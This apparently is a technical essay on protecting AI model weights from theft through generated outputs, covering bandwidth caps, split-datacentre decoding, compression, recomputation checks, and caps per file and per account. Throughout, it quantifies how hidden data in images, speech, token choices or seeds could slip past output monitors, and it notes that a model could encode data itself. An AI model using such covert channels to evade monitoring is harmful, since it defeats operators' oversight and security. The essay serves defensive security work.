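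*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The draft standard comes from a task force run by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology.

The draft adds guidance to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Under control SC-7(10), organizations are to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, and to test whether they can. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated network that holds the weights. The limit should hold even if nobody notices the theft. Each organization sets the rate based on its model's size and the threats it expects. The task force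 wrote this guidance itself, and NIST is developing separate guidance for AI systems.

Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach requires the weights to be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the organization needs other controls. The draft covers a network with no outside connections, which a developer would use for its own research, so it does not cover a public image service.

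### Why images and audio break the condition

At 1.5 megabytes each, 100 million images a day come to 150 terabytes. A server-level sender who filled those files with weights instead of pictures could move one terabyte in about 10 minutes. A million hours of speech a day, as MP3 at 128 kilobits per second, comes to 58 terabytes, so the same transfer would take about 25 minutes. These times are calculated, not measured, and such a theft would be obvious because every customer would receive garbage. Still, a cap set just above a media service's normal traffic would not slow the transfer.

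Greenblatt expected a leading model's compressed text output to be about as large as its weights or smaller. Over six months, the images would total 27,000 terabytes, thousands of times the 1 to 5 terabytes assumed for the weights. A cap that made leaking one terabyte take two years would allow 1.37 gigabytes of output a day, or about 900 finished images, which is too few for any popular service to operate.

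### Decoding outside the boundary

For text, Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres:

1. The outer centre receives a question, gives it a number and passes it to the inner centre together with a random seed.
2. The inner centre, the only place with the weights, writes the answer and compresses it with the help of a weaker model.
3. The outer centre has a copy of the weaker model. It uses this copy to unpack the answer and sends the answer to the user.

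Compression works here because the weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one writes, and predictable words take up few bits. The question, discarded drafts and the model's private reasoning never have to be sent out. The weaker model must be one the operator would accept losing.

An image service could do the same with a neural tokenizer, sending only the symbols from the inner centre and running the decoder in the outer centre. A code of 1,024 symbols takes 1.28 kilobytes, so 100 million images a day need 128 gigabytes. Leaking one terabyte of weights would take about 8 days, even if every code carried nothing but weights.

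This figure overstates the method's benefit, because it compares 1.5 megabytes for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels with 1.28 kilobytes for one of 256 by 256. At the same level of detail, the larger image needs 20.5 kilobytes, and one terabyte can leave in under 12 hours. To keep the time at 8 days, each symbol would have to cover 32 by 32 pixels, or the outer centre would have to enlarge a small picture. Either way, the decoder would have to invent more of the detail.

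Text compresses much further. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations and compared the result with the original size, counting every token at its full uncompressed length. Gzip, a standard compression program, reduced the text to 0.77 of that size, and compression with the openly available model Mistral-7B reduced it to 0.18. Small adapters trained on particular topics, such as code or philosophy, lowered this to 0.09, or 0.10 when software had to pick the adapter from the user's prompt alone. A token from Mistral's vocabulary takes 15 bits uncompressed, so 0.10 is about 1.5 bits per token, which is 15 times the rate in Greenblatt's example.

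Lossy compression of text saves more. When the researchers prompted a model to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the ratio fell to between 0.034 and 0.039. In their most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and only the large model's ten replies cross the boundary, which gives a ratio of 0.0006 to 0.004. Depending on the benchmark, the small model then solved 7% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved.

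Much of the improvement in the ten-bit result came from the extra thinking rather than the ten bits. When the small model answered its own questions, it recovered 28% of the geometry problems, compared with 37% with the large model's help. On algebra, the help made no clear difference. The result is also weaker because the large model could see the correct answer while it replied, which it couldn't do in a real service.

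A media service can use text compression if its language model and image generator are separate. The language model stays inside and sends out only a prompt. The generator runs in the outer centre, where it picks its own seed and makes the picture. A 100-word prompt is about 133 tokens, or roughly 25 bytes at 1.5 bits per token. Similarly, a voice service that sends out text and produces the speech outside would need about 5 bits per second, down from 120 for uncompressed text.

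| What crosses the boundary | Daily traffic | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million finished images, 1.5 MB each | 150 TB | 10 minutes |
| 100 million codes for 1024 by 1024 pixels | 2 TB | 12 hours |
| 100 million codes for 256 by 256 pixels | 128 GB | 8 days |
| 100 million compressed prompts | 2.5 GB | 400 days |
| 1 million hours of speech, MP3 at 128 kbps | 58 TB | 25 minutes |
| 1 million hours, EnCodec codes at 6 kbps | 2.7 TB | 9 hours |
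| 1 million hours, EnCodec codes at 1.5 kbps | 675 GB | 36 hours |
| 1 million hours, compressed text | 2.3 GB | 440 days |

Under the cap of 1.37 gigabytes a day, the operator could send about 900 finished images, 1.1 million small codes or 55 million prompts. The prompt and speech figures are rough, because Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured chatbot answers rather than image prompts or conversation. This arrangement protects only the language model, because the image or speech generator sits outside the boundary, where a thief can take it directly. A single model that produces both text and pictures can't be split this way.

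Text compression also has the practical weakness that both centres must calculate exactly the same probabilities. After one mismatch, the rest of the text can decode into nonsense, and rounding differences between machines are enough to cause one. Rounding differences do less damage to an image sent as a plain list of symbols, because in the decoder they only change a few pixels slightly.

### Would anyone notice the missing pictures?

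One objection to all these worst cases is that stealing terabytes this way would be conspicuous. Greenblatt argues that a thief would need either a huge amount of fake traffic or control over a large share of real answers for a long time, and that users would notice answers that were strange or worse than usual. He also doubts that anyone can hide data in text quickly without spoiling the text.

The objection rules out the 10-minute theft. It is much weaker against hiding data in finished images, because each image can carry the payload and still be the picture the customer asked for. At the planning rate of 30,000 bits per image, leaking one terabyte takes less than three days.

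A short code has little room for anything except the picture, so weights written into it would replace visible content. But many different pictures could satisfy the same prompt, and a thief can hide data in the choice among them without losing quality, just as a sender can hide data in a generator's starting noise. To prevent this, the operator has to check that the random choices were actually random.

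### Checking outputs by recomputation

An operator can enforce a cap by counting bytes, without reading any of them. Recomputation requires a record of the content. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* draws the same line between limits on the amount and rate of communication and systems that log a model's inputs and outputs and run them again. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.)

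Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 scheme does this for text. A language model's random choices come from a seed, so a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should write the same answer. The machine that passes messages to users logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and repeats the calculation, and a security team investigates any large differences.

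The order in which a processor adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling, and each order rounds differently, so repeating a calculation can give a slightly different result. Without this variation, a thief on the server would have no choice of tokens in which to hide data. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out in more than one way. The checker therefore estimates how likely an honest run with that seed would have been to produce each token, and it accepts tokens above a set likelihood. The thief can hide data only by choosing among acceptable tokens, which carries one bit when there are two and nothing when there is only one.

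Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four openly available models with 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. The 0.5% limit on the hidden share, and the resulting 200-fold slowdown, come from the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 1 in 100 and the body of the paper as 1 in 10,000. On a busy service, the security team could deal with the alarms at 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 100.

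Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process the finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Checking a random sample of messages can also be enough. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

The bound holds only if the intruder controls neither the verification server nor the logs, can't predict which messages the server will check, and can't influence the seeds. An intruder who could choose the seeds could encode data in them, and the server would still reproduce every answer exactly. The check also can't detect data sent by the model alone. For example, if the model encodes data by making the bus red, an honest rerun will produce the same red bus.

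Rinberg and colleagues tested only text, so the 200-fold figure doesn't carry over to images or audio. The method should transfer most easily to speech, music and image generators that produce tokens. A diffusion model has no tokens to compare. The checker can rerun it from the same seed, but rounding may make the new picture slightly different, so the operator has to decide how much difference to allow. Even a tolerance of one step up or down in each colour value gives the thief three options for each of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 image, or about 312,000 bits in total.

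An operator could avoid that problem by using the same hardware and processing a fixed number of requests at a time, so that the calculation is exactly repeatable, and treating any difference as an alarm. The operator could also convert both images into short sequences of symbols and compare those. If 2% of 1,024 symbols had two acceptable values, each image could still carry about 20 hidden bits. The 2% figure comes from text, and the share for images could be far higher. Diffusion models' outputs also can't be checked in one pass, so each check takes as much computation as making the image. Checking one image in a hundred would add about 1% to the computing bill.

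### A cap on the number of files

If finished files have to cross the boundary, the operator can limit how many do. Rearranging the leak-time formula gives the largest safe number per day:

n = S / (f c T)

S, f and c have the same meanings as before, and T is now the number of days the operator wants a theft to take. The table sets T at two years and f at 1, which means the thief controls and collects every image.

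| Hidden bits per image | Images a day, 1 TB | Images a day, 5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 456,509 (lossless files) | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| 30,000 (planning rate per megapixel) | 365,000 | 1.8 million |
| 8,100 (generator noise, after JPEG) | 1.35 million | 6.8 million |
| 927 (Chunky Seal, after JPEG) | 12 million | 59 million |
| 20 (recomputed codes, hypothetical) | 550 million | 2.7 billion |
| 10 (Pulsar, after JPEG) | 1.1 billion | 5.5 billion |

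For speech at 225 bits per second, the cap for one terabyte is 13,500 hours a day.

A service with 100 million images a day could therefore send only 12% of them at 927 bits per image, and just over 1% at 8,100. The limits become much more practical if the operator expects to find an intruder sooner. With T at 30 days, the caps for one terabyte rise to 288 million and 33 million images a day. A cap gives the operator time to detect the theft, so these higher caps offer protection only if the operator has a realistic way of noticing it within a month.

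The protection from a cap on files depends on the estimate of c. If someone finds a way to hide twice as much in each file, the same cap allows twice the leak, and nothing in the operator's statistics changes. A cap on bytes doesn't depend on this estimate, which is a strong reason to send short codes where the quality allows it. An operator who has to count finished files should use the planning rate of 30,000 bits, not the result of one hiding method.

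A smaller payload, such as compressed weights or a smaller model, needs a tighter cap. If an image generator's own weights took up 20 gigabytes and each image could carry 8,100 hidden bits, a cap of 27,000 images a day would delay a full leak for two years. Delaying a full leak of a 200-megabyte adapter for 30 days would require a cap of 6,600 images a day, or 330 for a 10-megabyte adapter.

Greenblatt suggests that an operator could make slow theft harder, without lowering the cap, by regularly reshuffling the model's internal units. A transformer, the usual design for language models, works exactly the same after its units change places, as long as the connections between them move too. But pieces of the weights taken on different days would not fit together unless the intruder first sorted the units into a standard order, which takes work on the server that someone might notice.

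### Per-account caps and bursts

Only the images that the thief collects count toward the leak. A cap on each account limits those images directly without limiting total output. If the thief runs *a* accounts, each may receive at most *S* / (*a c T*) images a day. The next table applies this formula to one terabyte held for two years. The larger number of accounts is Brown and colleagues' upper limit for fake accounts.

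| Hidden bits per image | 10,000 fake accounts | 200,000 fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 927 | 1,180 images a day each | 59 |
| 8,100 | 135 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 37 | 2 |

Few customers would mind a limit of 59 images a day, but many would find the service useless with a limit of two. The per-account cap therefore works only if opening fake accounts is difficult, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining lower limits for suspicious users with identity checks. The cap also fails if the thief can collect images without an account, for example from a public gallery of users' pictures.

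A total cap limits the leak no matter how many accounts the thief has. But one heavy user or a vandal can use up the day's allowance for everybody, and the operator will face pressure to raise the cap whenever the service grows. The two limits cover different weaknesses, so a service that can run both should do so, with the total cap enforced on hardware the intruder doesn't control.

Demand for images is uneven. A strict daily limit would fail on busy days, so operators may want to let unused allowance accumulate up to some amount B. With a daily rate r, the most that can leave in t days is

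B + r t.

If B is ten days' worth, a cap designed for 730 days still holds for 720. Manual exceptions shorten that period more, since raising the limit tenfold for a single week uses up an extra 63 days' worth.

The burst allowance has to be a single budget for the whole service. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft in which 10,000 servers simultaneously leak one ten-thousandth of the weights each. If the weights total one terabyte, each server sends 100 megabytes, the size of 67 ordinary images. A burst limit that seems harmless for one server could therefore allow the entire model to leak before anyone could react.

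The byte counters need protection too. Greenblatt recommends cables that physically can't exceed the permitted rate, and several independent counters on the same optical fibre, some made with different manufacturing processes in case one contains a hidden flaw. The operator must also keep message timing from carrying extra data, which a byte counter doesn't register.

### Keys and other small secrets

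An output cap low enough to protect a 256-bit key would make the service unusable. Even if each image could hide only 10 bits, the service could send at most 25 images over the key's lifetime without leaking the whole key.

Security engineers faced the same problem long before AI. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, included guidelines for covert channels, which are ways to pass data that the designers never intended for communication. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

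| Rate, bits per second | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (audit threshold) | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 (acceptable in most settings) | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 (high) | 3 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 127,000 (two-year cap for 1 TB) | 0.002 seconds | 2 years |

An output cap that protects one terabyte of weights for two years still allows more than 1,000 times the rate that the Orange Book classed as high. Even at the rate it classed as acceptable, a key can leak in four minutes. Speech alone, carrying 225 hidden bits per second, exceeds the high threshold. A model that can choose a 32-bit seed for one image every ten seconds sends 3.2 bits per second, which is above the acceptable level but far too slow to matter for weights.

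The way to protect small secrets is to keep them where neither the model nor the server can read them. Thiergart and colleagues require each AI chip to have a separate, secure component that stores its cryptographic keys out of reach of the host computer. A program can use this component to encrypt or decrypt data without receiving the key. An intruder might still misuse the key while inside the system but couldn't send it out in a generated image. If keys are replaced often, any that do leak are less valuable.

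User records need a different kind of protection, because the model has to read them to be useful. The operator can give each conversation access only to the records of the person in it. If a session needs other people's private records, the operator can block it from sending images or audio to outsiders. Either rule prevents the leak, however much hidden data the files can carry.
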